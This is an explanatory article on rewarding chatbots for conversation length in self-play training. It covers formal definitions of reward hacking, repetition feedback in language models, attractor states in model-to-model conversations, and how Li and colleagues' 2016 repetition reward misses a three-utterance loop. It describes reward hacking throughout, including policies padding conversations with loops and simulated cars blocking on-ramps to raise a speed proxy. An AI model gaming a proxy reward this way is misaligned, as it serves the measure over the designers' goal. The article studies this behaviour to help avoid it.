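# Conversation-length rewards in self-play dialogue training and the repetitive loops they can reward

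## What it means to reward a chatbot for long conversations

A conversation-length reward is a training signal for chatbots that grows with the number of utterances in a conversation. These chatbots mostly make small talk, and researchers often train them in self-play, where two copies of a chatbot talk to each other without a human. Researchers use length as a proxy for how engaging a conversation is, which is much harder to measure. But two chatbots can also talk for a very long time in a repetitive loop, where the same few utterances or near copies of them keep recurring in the same order.

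### From imitation to reward

Training usually starts with supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to imitate many human dialogues, until the model gives high probability to what the humans did next. This can work with very little data if the domain is narrow. Williams and Zweig (2016), in *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, built an assistant that places phone calls and wrote 21 example dialogues for it. After training on 20 of them, the model predicted over 90% of the turns in the remaining one, but it got only about half of the dialogues entirely right.

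A chatbot trained to imitate conversations also learns their typical length. In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) trained on conversations from a Chinese web forum and noted that 45.35% of them had five turns or fewer. Supervised training does nothing to favour longer conversations, and it optimises each choice without regard to its later effects.

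Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to increase a number rather than to copy examples. In dialogue, the state is the conversation so far. The action is what the chatbot does next, which can be a whole reply or only a decision about what kind of reply to give. The dialogue policy is the part of the chatbot that maps states to actions. A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the sum of rewards over the whole conversation. Many systems discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $n$ turns from now by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

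*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, a chatbot with 22 response models that propose candidate replies to the user. Unless one of the replies has priority, the policy picks one, and that choice is the action. In one version of the training, the return is the score from 1 to 5 that the user gave at the end of the conversation.

How does a number at the end change the choices in the middle? The classic answer is REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In the form that Williams and Zweig use, the update after each conversation is

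$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \Big(\sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t; w)\Big)(R - b)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\alpha$ for a small step size, and $\pi(a_t \mid h_t; w)$ for the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. $R$ is the return of this conversation and $b$ is an estimate of the average return. The sum in the large brackets is the direction that moves the weights toward making this conversation's actions more likely. The factor $(R - b)$ determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. If $b$ is 8, a conversation with a return of 12 gives a factor of +4 and its actions become more likely, while a return of 5 gives −3 and makes them less likely.

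The update applies to all of the chatbot's actions in a conversation, not only the one that deserved the credit. If $R$ is the length of the conversation, and one runs to 20 utterances when the average is 8, everything the chatbot did in it becomes more likely, including both the good question that revived the conversation and the eleven dull repetitions after it.

Learning of this kind takes many conversations. Williams and Zweig ran up to 10,000 per experiment, and some runs that started from random weights still had not found a complete policy. Training on a handful of example dialogues beforehand made learning faster and steadier, which is a good reason to start with supervised training. They wrote a 314-line Python program, called a user simulator, to play the human side. It picked a name and a phone type at random, usually answered questions, and could give up.

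A simulator like that needs a goal to pursue. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, note that rule-based simulators become infeasible for complex tasks that have no explicit agenda. Small talk has no agenda, but a second copy of the chatbot is an easy substitute for the simulator. Simulation also makes rollouts possible, which are simulated continuations of a conversation. Averaging the results of several rollouts that start just after an action gives an estimate of that action's value. If the rollouts after a question last 6, 9 and 15 further utterances, a system that rewards length gives the question an estimated value of 10.

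### Small talk has no success test

Task systems are easier to evaluate than open-ended chatbots because they have an explicit objective. A phone assistant, for example, either places the right call or it doesn't. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) make this point in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, and name the lack of such an objective as a main obstacle for open-ended chat. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) remark in *Conversational AI* that if a user asks what the chatbot thinks of Barack Obama, there are hundreds of distinct and reasonable answers. Most of these answers share few words, so comparing a reply with a reference reply does not help much either.

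Both of these papers come out of the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million university competition that Amazon announced in September 2016. The challenge was to build a "socialbot" that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation with a person for 20 minutes. The first winner, Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds per conversation in the finals, with an average score of 3.17 out of 5, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020).

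Ram and colleagues described the aim as conversations that were coherent, relevant and interesting, and that kept users engaged as long as possible. Xu and colleagues cite them only for the last part, to support the claim that chatbots without a task are often built to keep users engaged for as long as possible. They then made expected conversation length the larger part of a training reward, probably because a program can count the utterances in any simulated conversation, while coherence and interest need a judge.

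Venkatesh and colleagues used the number of turns and the duration of a conversation as indicators of engagement. They noted that a socialbot's misunderstandings can also add turns, because the frustrated user has to rephrase and clarify. They judged this effect negligible based on a random sample of conversations, but still recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to rate more than 10,000 conversations specifically for engagement.

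The length of a conversation with a person can indicate engagement because people can stop whenever they like. A bored user can leave, so a user who stays is probably not too bored, though how closely length tracks satisfaction in real users is a separate empirical question. In self-play nobody gets bored, so unless the designers build in some reason for a simulated conversation to end, its length is very weak evidence of whether anyone would have wanted to continue.

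In the Alexa Prize, conversation length served mostly as an evaluation score rather than a training reward. Serban and colleagues trained MILABOT using user scores and crowdworkers' grades, and examined the number of turns afterwards. They estimated it by putting a constant reward of 1.0 per step into the formula they otherwise used to estimate the user score. This gave 10.08 steps for one policy and 3.66 for another, but they did not use these figures to update either policy's weights. In live use, the best version averaged 14.5 to 16.0 turns, and they concluded from this that it was likely the most engaging system in the competition.

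That conclusion may be wrong, but the only harm is the error itself. But if REINFORCE uses the same number as its reward, training will search over thousands of conversations for whatever raises it. Developers who keep the highest-scoring version also apply some selection pressure, though picking among a few finished systems is a much weaker search than adjusting every weight after every conversation.

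### The sign of the reward per turn

The simplest length reward is a constant $c$ for every turn, regardless of what is said. A conversation of $n$ turns then has a return of $c \cdot n$, so the sign of $c$ determines whether longer or shorter conversations get the higher return. With $c = +1$, conversations of 6 and 20 turns have returns of 6 and 20, so the longer one is favored. With $c = -0.1$, the returns are −0.6 and −2.0, so the shorter one is favored.

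The same holds at each decision. Ending the conversation is worth exactly 0 because no rewards follow it. If every further turn earns a positive reward, any continuation is better than ending, even a pointless one. Ending immediately is best if every further turn earns a negative reward and no positive reward comes at the end.

Researchers who train agents on learned rewards have run into both effects by accident. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of positive rewards "survival bias" and that of negative rewards "termination bias", and traces both to the implicit zero reward at the end state. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes a minimal example adapted from work by Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that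 ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one variant and −1 in the other. In the +1 variant, the best policy is to alternate between the two states until time runs out, which is a loop with a period of two.

Discounting weakens the incentive to prolong a conversation but doesn't remove it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an endless stream of +1 rewards is worth 20 and the first six turns are worth about 5.3, so the chatbot still gains a lot by continuing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the endless stream is worth only 2, and the first two turns provide 1.5 of that.

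A reward can favor long conversations without measuring length if every reply earns a positive score. Suppose that human raters grade each reply from 1 to 5 and that training adds up the grades. Eleven terrible replies then earn 11 points, while two excellent ones earn only 10. On a scale from −2 to +2, the eleven terrible replies earn −22 and the two excellent ones earn +4. Serban and colleagues used this second scale in the part of MILABOT's training that ran on simulated conversations. They also kept the discount factor at 0.5 or below in that part, so distant turns would have counted little on either scale.

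Rewards for task dialogue normally penalize length instead. For a restaurant-booking system, Shi and colleagues gave +1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for each additional turn, with a maximum of 10 turns. Leaving their discount aside, a success after three additional turns returns 0.7 and a success after eight returns 0.2, so the reward favors brevity. Even the slowest success still scores higher than an immediate failure, because the turn penalties total at most 1 while success and failure differ by 2. With a penalty of 0.3 per turn, a success after eight additional turns would return −1.4, and failing immediately would score higher, at −1. Williams and Zweig's reward also favored faster success, but without an explicit turn penalty. It was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.95, so a success ten turns away was worth about 0.6.

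In both systems, the success term defines the goal of the conversation, and the turn penalty only encourages the policy to reach it quickly. Open-ended chat has no success term, so if the turn penalty becomes a bonus, the policy is rewarded only for keeping the conversation going.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

When a chatbot is rewarded for long conversations, length is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the designers' goal. Reward hacking means increasing the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal, or harms it.

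Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

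A proxy reward is hackable if some move from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return $J_1$ but lowers the true return $J_2$. For example, suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal value. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is still safe. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

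Suppose the true goal is the number of utterances that add something new. Policy A produces conversations of 8 utterances, all new. Policy B produces 4 new ones and then repeats itself up to a limit of 20. The length reward ranks B over A by 20 to 8, but the true goal ranks A over B by 8 to 4, so the length reward and the true goal form a hackable pair. Now add a stopping rule that ends a simulated conversation when it looks repetitive, and suppose it stops B after two repeated utterances. B then scores 6 and A still scores 8, so the two rankings agree for these policies. But a policy C whose repetitions the test misses would still score 20.

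No amount of patching will make the rankings agree everywhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant across policies or both rank all policies the same way. They trace this result to the linearity of expected return, which is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Their definition is deliberately conservative, since two rewards count as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. Nearly every proxy is hackable by that standard, so the label does little to distinguish conversation length from other proxies.

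Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the condition too restrictive and start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes, and the two correlate under normal human driving. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway clear, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts this definition, as the less strict of the two.

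Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking fits dialogue well. Longer human conversations plausibly tend to be more interesting, and the natural base policy is the chatbot after supervised training. A repetitive loop in a simulated conversation raises the return without benefiting anyone, which is already reward hacking in the informal sense. Their definition also requires evidence that the chatbot trained for length is worse to talk to than the one it started from.

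## Why two chatbots talking to each other fall into loops

Chatbots fall into repetitive loops in self-play even when their training doesn't reward length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) gives two examples from a chatbot trained only to imitate film and television subtitles. The researchers supplied an opening question and let two copies of the chatbot continue the conversation.

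After "Where are you going?", one copy replied that it was going to the restroom and the other said "See you later". Every utterance after that was also "See you later", a loop with a period of one. The conversation that opened with "how old are you?" continued with "I'm 16" and "16?" before one copy replied "I don't know what you are talking about". The other replied "You don't know what you are saying", and the two lines kept alternating in a loop with a period of two.

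Li and colleagues blame supervised training, which doesn't account for repetition and favors generic replies because they are common in the data and fit many contexts. The goodbyes suggest another cause. People leave after they have both said "See you later", but the chatbots in these simulations had no way to end the conversation. They had to answer each goodbye, and another goodbye was a likely reply.

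Conversations between copies of a chatbot that had not been rewarded for length usually went wrong quickly. Li and colleagues started simulated conversations from 1,000 opening messages and counted the utterances until a copy gave a dull reply or nearly repeated itself. A plain supervised chatbot averaged 2.68 utterances, and the improved version that produced the two examples averaged 3.40.

### A fixed reply rule makes loops permanent

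Both copies of the chatbot used beam search to find highly probable replies, then reranked them to favor those that closely fit the preceding utterance. Neither step was random, so the same input always gave the same reply.

Write $u_t$ for utterance number $t$, and suppose that each utterance is a fixed function $f$ of the two before it:

$$u_{t+1} = f(u_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Both speakers use the same $f$ because they are copies of one chatbot. Now suppose that utterances $s$ and $s+1$ recur word for word $p$ utterances later, so that $u_{s+p} = u_s$ and $u_{s+p+1} = u_{s+1}$. The next utterance is then

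$$u_{s+p+2} = f(u_{s+p}, u_{s+p+1}) = f(u_s, u_{s+1}) = u_{s+2}$$

So utterances $s+1$ and $s+2$ have also recurred, and by the same step the utterance after them recurs too, and so on. From utterance $s$ onwards, the conversation repeats every $p$ utterances forever.

In the conversation about age, utterances 4 and 5 were repeated as 6 and 7, so $p = 2$. The transcript stops there, but utterance 8 would have had to repeat utterance 6. The period can also be odd, and then the copies swap lines on each pass. This happened in a three-utterance loop that Li and colleagues found after training the chatbot with rewards.

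If the chatbot can produce $M$ different utterances, there are $M^2$ possible pairs, so a long enough conversation must repeat one. But $M$ is far too large for this guarantee to matter in practice. Loops arrive early because chatbots rely on a few stock replies. If $f$ behaved like a random choice among $M$ replies, a pair would first recur after about $1.25M$ utterances on average, which is 25 utterances for 20 stock replies and 1,250 for 1,000. The 2016 chatbot looped much sooner than that because its stock replies led straight to each other.

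A longer memory makes an exact recurrence rarer. If the chatbot reads the last four utterances, all four have to recur in order, and with the same random choice among 20 replies, this takes about 500 utterances instead of 25. If it reads the whole conversation, its input never recurs exactly, because the history keeps growing, so the proof no longer applies. But the chatbot can still loop, for example by answering the tenth "See you later" the same way as the ninth.

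Random sampling also weakens the argument. Many chatbots draw each word according to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable reply, so any utterance can break the loop. If each utterance continues the loop with probability $q$, the loop takes $1/(1-q)$ utterances to break on average, which is 10 for $q = 0.9$ and 100 for $q = 0.99$. The conversation may then fall back into the same loop or into another. The size of $q$ is therefore important, and in language models $q$ grows as the loop goes on.

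### Each copy makes the next one more likely

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition changes these probabilities. Their 750-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia articles. When it always chose the most probable token, it continued a passage about a lunar crater by repeating one sentence about the crater's location over and over. In the human-written Wikipedia data, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

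For the measurement itself, they didn't let the model write anything. They took a sentence, pasted it into the context 100 times in a row, and read off the probability of each token in each copy. For copy $n$ of a sentence with $L$ tokens, the average is

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all earlier copies and the first } l-1 \text{ tokens of this one})$$

They did this for 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and levelled off higher, so a chatbot that always looks for its most probable reply selects the sentences it is most likely to get stuck repeating.

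*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.0. Repeating a sentence ten times also made that sentence much more probable in every language model tested, across a range of sizes.

When a model samples at random, the length of a loop depends heavily on the ceiling that the probability of each repeated token reaches. If every token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the model repeats the whole sentence with a probability of about 0.90, and the loop lasts around ten sentences. At 0.999 per token, it lasts around a hundred. A longer memory makes exact recurrence rarer, but it also lets more copies fit into the context, and each copy makes the next more likely.

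Researchers have tried to fix this both during text generation and during training. Xu, Liu and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues with observing the feedback loop earlier and with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most probable tokens. They suggest that random sampling helps because sampled sentences start out less probable, so they reinforce themselves less, and because the model doesn't always pick the copy even when it is the most probable continuation. Unlikelihood training, an earlier method from Welleck and colleagues, teaches the model to give a lower probability to tokens that have already appeared. Xu, Liu and colleagues object that it also penalizes useful repetition, such as a person's name in a long article.

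Their own method, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences. The loss for each token is smallest when its probability is $\lambda$ times what it was in the previous copy. With $\lambda = 1$, repetition no longer raises the probability, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.4 should fall to 0.2 in the next copy and 0.1 in the one after. They report that DITTO reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

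Recent speech models fall into loops even without a second chatbot. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested models that listen and speak at the same time by playing them one side of 40 recorded human conversations, for up to an hour each. The recorded person couldn't react to the model, so no partner could echo its repetitions back. Sustained repetition still set in during 65% of the runs with the model Moshi and 90% of those with PersonaPlex. After six minutes, one PersonaPlex run was stuck repeating "you go back to your normal life".

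Kim and colleagues then inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the context. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. This is better evidence of a feedback effect than the loops themselves, since they chose the word. They also made recently used words less probable and changed how the models' memory drops old material. Together, these changes cut the share of runs with repetition to 0% for Moshi and 2.5% for PersonaPlex, without retraining. But PersonaPlex still went silent for long stretches in 47.5% of runs, down from 85%.

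### What language models do when left to talk

The clearest recent examples of two models looping come from Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*. They connected Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) to Llama 2 (13 billion) and started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news stories and other sources. The models took turns until each had written 25 messages. In 35 conversations, they began copying each other's messages or writing very similar ones, usually until the end. One conversation got stuck on a list of places that "I like to go to", from the local grocery store to the local movie theater. The other 15 did not loop, though some drifted far from their subject or jumped abruptly to things like computer code.

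These were real loops, and they happened despite random sampling and between two different models, so loops don't require identical copies of one model. But the setup made them likely. Both models were base models, which continue text and have no training as conversation partners, and each received only the other's last message. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that the behavior of such a system depends on the rule for updating the context as well as on the language model. The figure of 35 out of 50 is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that can read the whole conversation.

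In the system card for its Claude 4 models, a report published with their release in May 2025, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. The copies received only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

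Anthropic mainly measured vocabulary. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. These counts show a drift in topic and style, but not whether the same messages kept returning in the same order. The printed endings do come close to a loop, with the copies trading short messages about silence and stillness.

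It is also unclear how many of the conversations reached the final stage. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, put it at over 90%, but the system card gives that figure only for the turn to philosophy and "most" for the final stage. Anthropic's Kyle Fish, in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, recalls that basically all of the conversations followed the pattern.

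When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. So the final state depends partly on forcing the conversation to continue, as it did with "See you later".

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models and classified how they ended. The spiritual bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but newer models fell into other loops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 57%. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not conclude. In one excerpt, a copy promises not to answer if another symbol comes and the other agrees to let this be the last word, but the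 exchange continues with a turtle emoji.

This dialogue is much more articulate than the 2016 chatbot's, but the situation is almost the same, with two speakers who have said goodbye and must keep talking. Anthropic describes "repetitive loops with no outwardly apparent purpose", but its categories cover how conversations end and not whether they repeat exactly, so an exchange of single emoji could be a strict loop or a varied sequence.

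In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander suggests that the drift happens because tiny biases accumulate when a model's output keeps returning as its input. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth reply would be over four times as effusive as the first message. This is a hypothesis rather than a measured result, but it would also explain why different models end up in different places.

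Ko and Geiping tested whether models have such characteristic end states when the topic is fixed. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with copies of the same model on both sides, and converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. They then scored how far a model's final replies lay from those of the nearest other model:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

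Here $d^2(A,B)$ is the mean squared distance between the final replies of models $A$ and $B$, and $W(A)$ is the mean squared distance of $A$'s final replies from their own center. The scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take values above 1 as a sign of separation. But $d^2(A,B)$ equals the squared distance between the two centers plus $W(A) + W(B)$, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2.

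Ko and Geiping's repeated runs are more convincing. Selected models returned to similar regions under three random seeds, and models still separated from one another when neither copy had a side to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5 also commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, and Anthropic found the same habit in half of that model's open-ended conversations. This is a drift in style, and Ko and Geiping did not measure verbatim repetition. As an example of a strict loop, they cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a text paraphrased repeatedly settles into alternating between two versions.

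None of these experiments rewarded a model for prolonging the conversation, so a loop in a chatbot trained for length doesn't show that the reward caused it. The same chatbot may have looped before training. But the reward could easily make the looping worse. Unless a stopping rule cuts them short, a chatbot that already loops will produce some very long conversations from the start of training, and REINFORCE will make them more likely. Judging the effect of a length reward therefore requires comparing how often the same chatbot loops before and after training.

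## Li and colleagues (2016): two simulated speakers and a penalty on repetition

Li and colleagues tried to train their chatbot to stop getting stuck in loops. They let two copies of it talk to each other and rewarded each utterance for being easy to answer, for differing from the same speaker's previous utterance, and for being coherent. None of these rewards measured conversation length, which they used only afterwards to compare the trained chatbot with earlier versions. A reward for length therefore can't explain the loop they found after training.

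The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls Li and colleagues' work the first attempt to use reinforcement learning in a fully end-to-end chatbot, in which one neural network turns the conversation so far into a reply. Each action is a whole utterance, which can be any length, so there are infinitely many possible actions. The survey adds that the reinforcement learning was fairly standard and the hard part was finding an effective reward.

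### Three rewards for each utterance

The reward for ease of answering depends on a list $S$ of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". For an utterance $a$, it is

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p_{\text{sup}}(s \mid a)$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of dull replies, $N_s$ is the number of tokens in dull reply $s$, and $p_{\text{sup}}(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the supervised chatbot would answer $a$ with $s$. The supervised chatbot stays fixed while the policy changes. If it gives every token of the eight dull replies a probability of 0.5, $r_1$ is 0.69, and if it gives every token a probability of 0.1, $r_1$ rises to 2.30.

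This reward applies to the utterance before a dull reply, not the dull reply itself. In the looping conversation about age, Li and colleagues blamed the first "I don't know what you are talking about" because it gave the other copy no way to continue. They compared this to the "yes, and" rule of improvised comedy. They admitted that eight phrases can't cover every dull reply, but expected a chatbot that avoids these eight to avoid similar ones, because the network represents many dull replies with similar vectors.

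The second reward, for information flow, is the one that targets repetition:

$$r_2 = -\log \frac{h_{p_i} \cdot h_{p_{i+1}}}{\lVert h_{p_i}\rVert \, \lVert h_{p_{i+1}}\rVert}$$

The vectors $h_{p_i}$ and $h_{p_{i+1}}$ represent two consecutive utterances by the same speaker, and the fraction is their cosine similarity. If the speaker repeats itself exactly, the similarity is 1 and the reward is 0. The reward rises to 0.69 at a similarity of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so the penalty for repetition is a smaller reward, not a negative one.

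As written, the formula is undefined when the similarity is zero or negative. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* gives a version that first passes the similarity through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This solves the problem but narrows the reward's range to between 0.31 for identical vectors and 1.31 for opposite ones.

A chatbot could raise both of these rewards by producing surprising nonsense. Li and colleagues anticipated this and added a reward for coherence:

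$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{sup}}(a \mid p_i, q_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i \mid a)$$

The first term is higher when the supervised chatbot assigns a higher probability to $a$ as a reply to the last two utterances, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The second comes from a model trained in the opposite direction, which estimates how likely the message $q_i$ is given the reply. "I don't know" can score high on the first term because it fits almost any question, but it scores low on the second because it gives no hint of what the question was.

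The total reward for an utterance is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

The weights determine how much coherence the chatbot should give up to avoid repeating itself. Replacing an exact repetition with an utterance whose similarity to the previous one is 0.5 adds 0.25 × 0.69, or about 0.17, to the total reward. A drop of 0.35 in the coherence term $r_3$ cancels this gain. $r_3$ falls that much if the typical probability of the new utterance's tokens is about 30% lower and nothing else changes. When every new reply fits much worse than the old one, the chatbot gets a higher reward by repeating itself.

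### From subtitles to simulated conversations

Training began with about 80 million pairs from the OpenSubtitles collection of film and television subtitles. The supervised chatbot learned to predict each line from the two lines before it. This chatbot gave so many dull replies that starting the simulations with it would have given the policy little variety to learn from.

Li and colleagues therefore first used reinforcement learning on single replies to train the model to give replies with high mutual information, meaning here a high score on the coherence formula. Supervised learning initially handled the beginning of each reply and reinforcement learning handled the rest, but they gradually extended reinforcement learning to the whole reply.

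The two copies then started talking to each other. The first copy received a message from the subtitles, its reply went to the second copy, and so on. The state was always the last two utterances, so neither copy had access to anything earlier. An opening message like "why?" gives a chatbot little to respond to, so from 10 million messages the researchers kept the 0.8 million least likely to get the reply "I don't know what you are talking about".

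Training followed a curriculum from easy cases to harder ones, with simulated conversations that were two utterances long at first and never longer than five. The limit kept computation down, because five candidate replies at each step produce 25 possible continuations after two steps and 3,125 after five.

The researchers then updated the policy with REINFORCE, using the sum of the rewards over the simulated conversation. A question like "Why are you asking?" may receive little reward itself, but the model becomes more likely to ask it if the utterances that follow score well.

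According to Li and colleagues, the training curriculum set the number of utterances in a conversation, so the chatbot couldn't get more reward by prolonging it, as it could under a length reward.

### Longer conversations in the length test

In the length test, Li and colleagues ended each of 1,000 simulated conversations at the first dull reply or near repetition. A program detected dull replies with a list of eight phrases, and it counted two consecutive utterances by the same speaker as a near repetition if the two shared more than 80% of their words. Li and colleagues also kept every conversation below eight utterances to reduce the risk of circular dialogues.

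The chatbot trained in simulation averaged 4.48 utterances per conversation, compared with 3.40 for the mutual information version and 2.68 for the plain supervised one. It also used more varied language, with a ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.017, compared with 0.011 and 0.0062 for the other two.

This is a clear improvement, but the test closely resembles the training reward. Both penalize dull replies and similarity between a speaker's consecutive utterances, so the longer conversations mainly show that training reduced the faults it targeted. Li and colleagues also didn't test the three rewards separately, so it's unclear how much the information-flow reward contributed.

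Li and colleagues' own examples suggest that training delayed the repetitive loops more than it removed them. After training, the conversation about age continued with "I'm 16. Why are you asking?", "I thought you were 12" and "What made you think so?" But the next two utterances were the same two that had formed the loop before training, and they came only one utterance later than they had then. Li and colleagues describe the trained chatbot as lasting longer before it falls into "conversational black holes".

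A separate group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), got similar numbers in *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation* when they trained their own version of the method on subtitles. Its conversations averaged 4.38 utterances, compared with 2.39 for a supervised chatbot. On Twitter conversations, the averages were 7.32 and 5.82. Switching to Twitter data and opening messages thus lengthened the supervised chatbot's conversations by more than reinforcement learning did on either dataset. The test conversations had a limit of eight utterances, so an average of 7.32 leaves little room to distinguish a good chatbot from one that repeats itself.

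### What human judges preferred

Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the new chatbot with the mutual information version. Three judges assessed each item, and ties were allowed.

| Comparison | Items | New chatbot preferred | Mutual information version preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
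| Quality of a simulated conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The judges rated the new chatbot's individual replies about as good as the mutual information version's, but clearly preferred its conversations, as one would hope from a method that rewards later consequences. The new chatbot often ended its replies with a question, which gave the other speaker something to answer. When asked for its full name, it replied "What's yours?", while the mutual information version had said "I have no idea".

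The judges only read these conversations, though. Zhang and colleagues also had three judges chat with a chatbot trained with their version of the method, 25 times each, and let them stop whenever they wanted. These conversations averaged 8.84 turns, and the judges' average satisfaction was 1.97 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant neutral. No one chatted with the supervised version for comparison, so the method may still have made live conversations better.

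### The loop about names and ages

When Li and colleagues examined the new chatbot's errors, they found that it sometimes entered a longer loop. In one example, copy A asked "What's your name?" and copy B answered "Daniel." A asked "How old are you?" and B replied "Twelve. What's your name?" A also gave its name as Daniel, B asked how old it was, and A replied "Twelve. What's your name?" B answered "Daniel" again, A asked "How old are you?" again, and the cycle repeated. The same example appears in *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the dissertation of the paper's first author, Jiwei Li.

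The loop has three lines, "Daniel.", "How old are you?" and "Twelve. What's your name?", so the two copies swap lines on each pass. B says "Daniel.", then "Twelve. What's your name?", then "How old are you?" before returning to "Daniel.", so neither speaker says the same thing twice in a row.

The information-flow reward doesn't catch this three-utterance loop because it compares consecutive utterances by the same speaker, which are two places apart in the conversation ($u_t$ and $u_{t+2}$). In a loop of $p$ different utterances, these two are the same only if $p$ is 1 or 2. The reward therefore discourages both loops seen before training, the endless "See you later" ($p = 1$) and the two alternating lines about not knowing ($p = 2$). When $p$ is 3, it always compares two different lines. The 80% rule in the length test also misses this loop, because it compares the same pairs and they have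 no words in common.

Li and colleagues call this a cycle "with length greater than one", presumably because they count the turns of a single speaker. In a two-utterance loop, each speaker repeats one line. Here each speaker repeats three lines, so the loop is six utterances long.

The other two rewards may favor this loop, because each question has an obvious answer that isn't on the list of dull replies, and each answer fits its question. "Twelve. What's your name?" also ends with a question, as did the new chatbot's replies that were easier to answer. Ending with a question can keep a conversation going for a few utterances, but it can also lead the speakers to repeat the same exchange.

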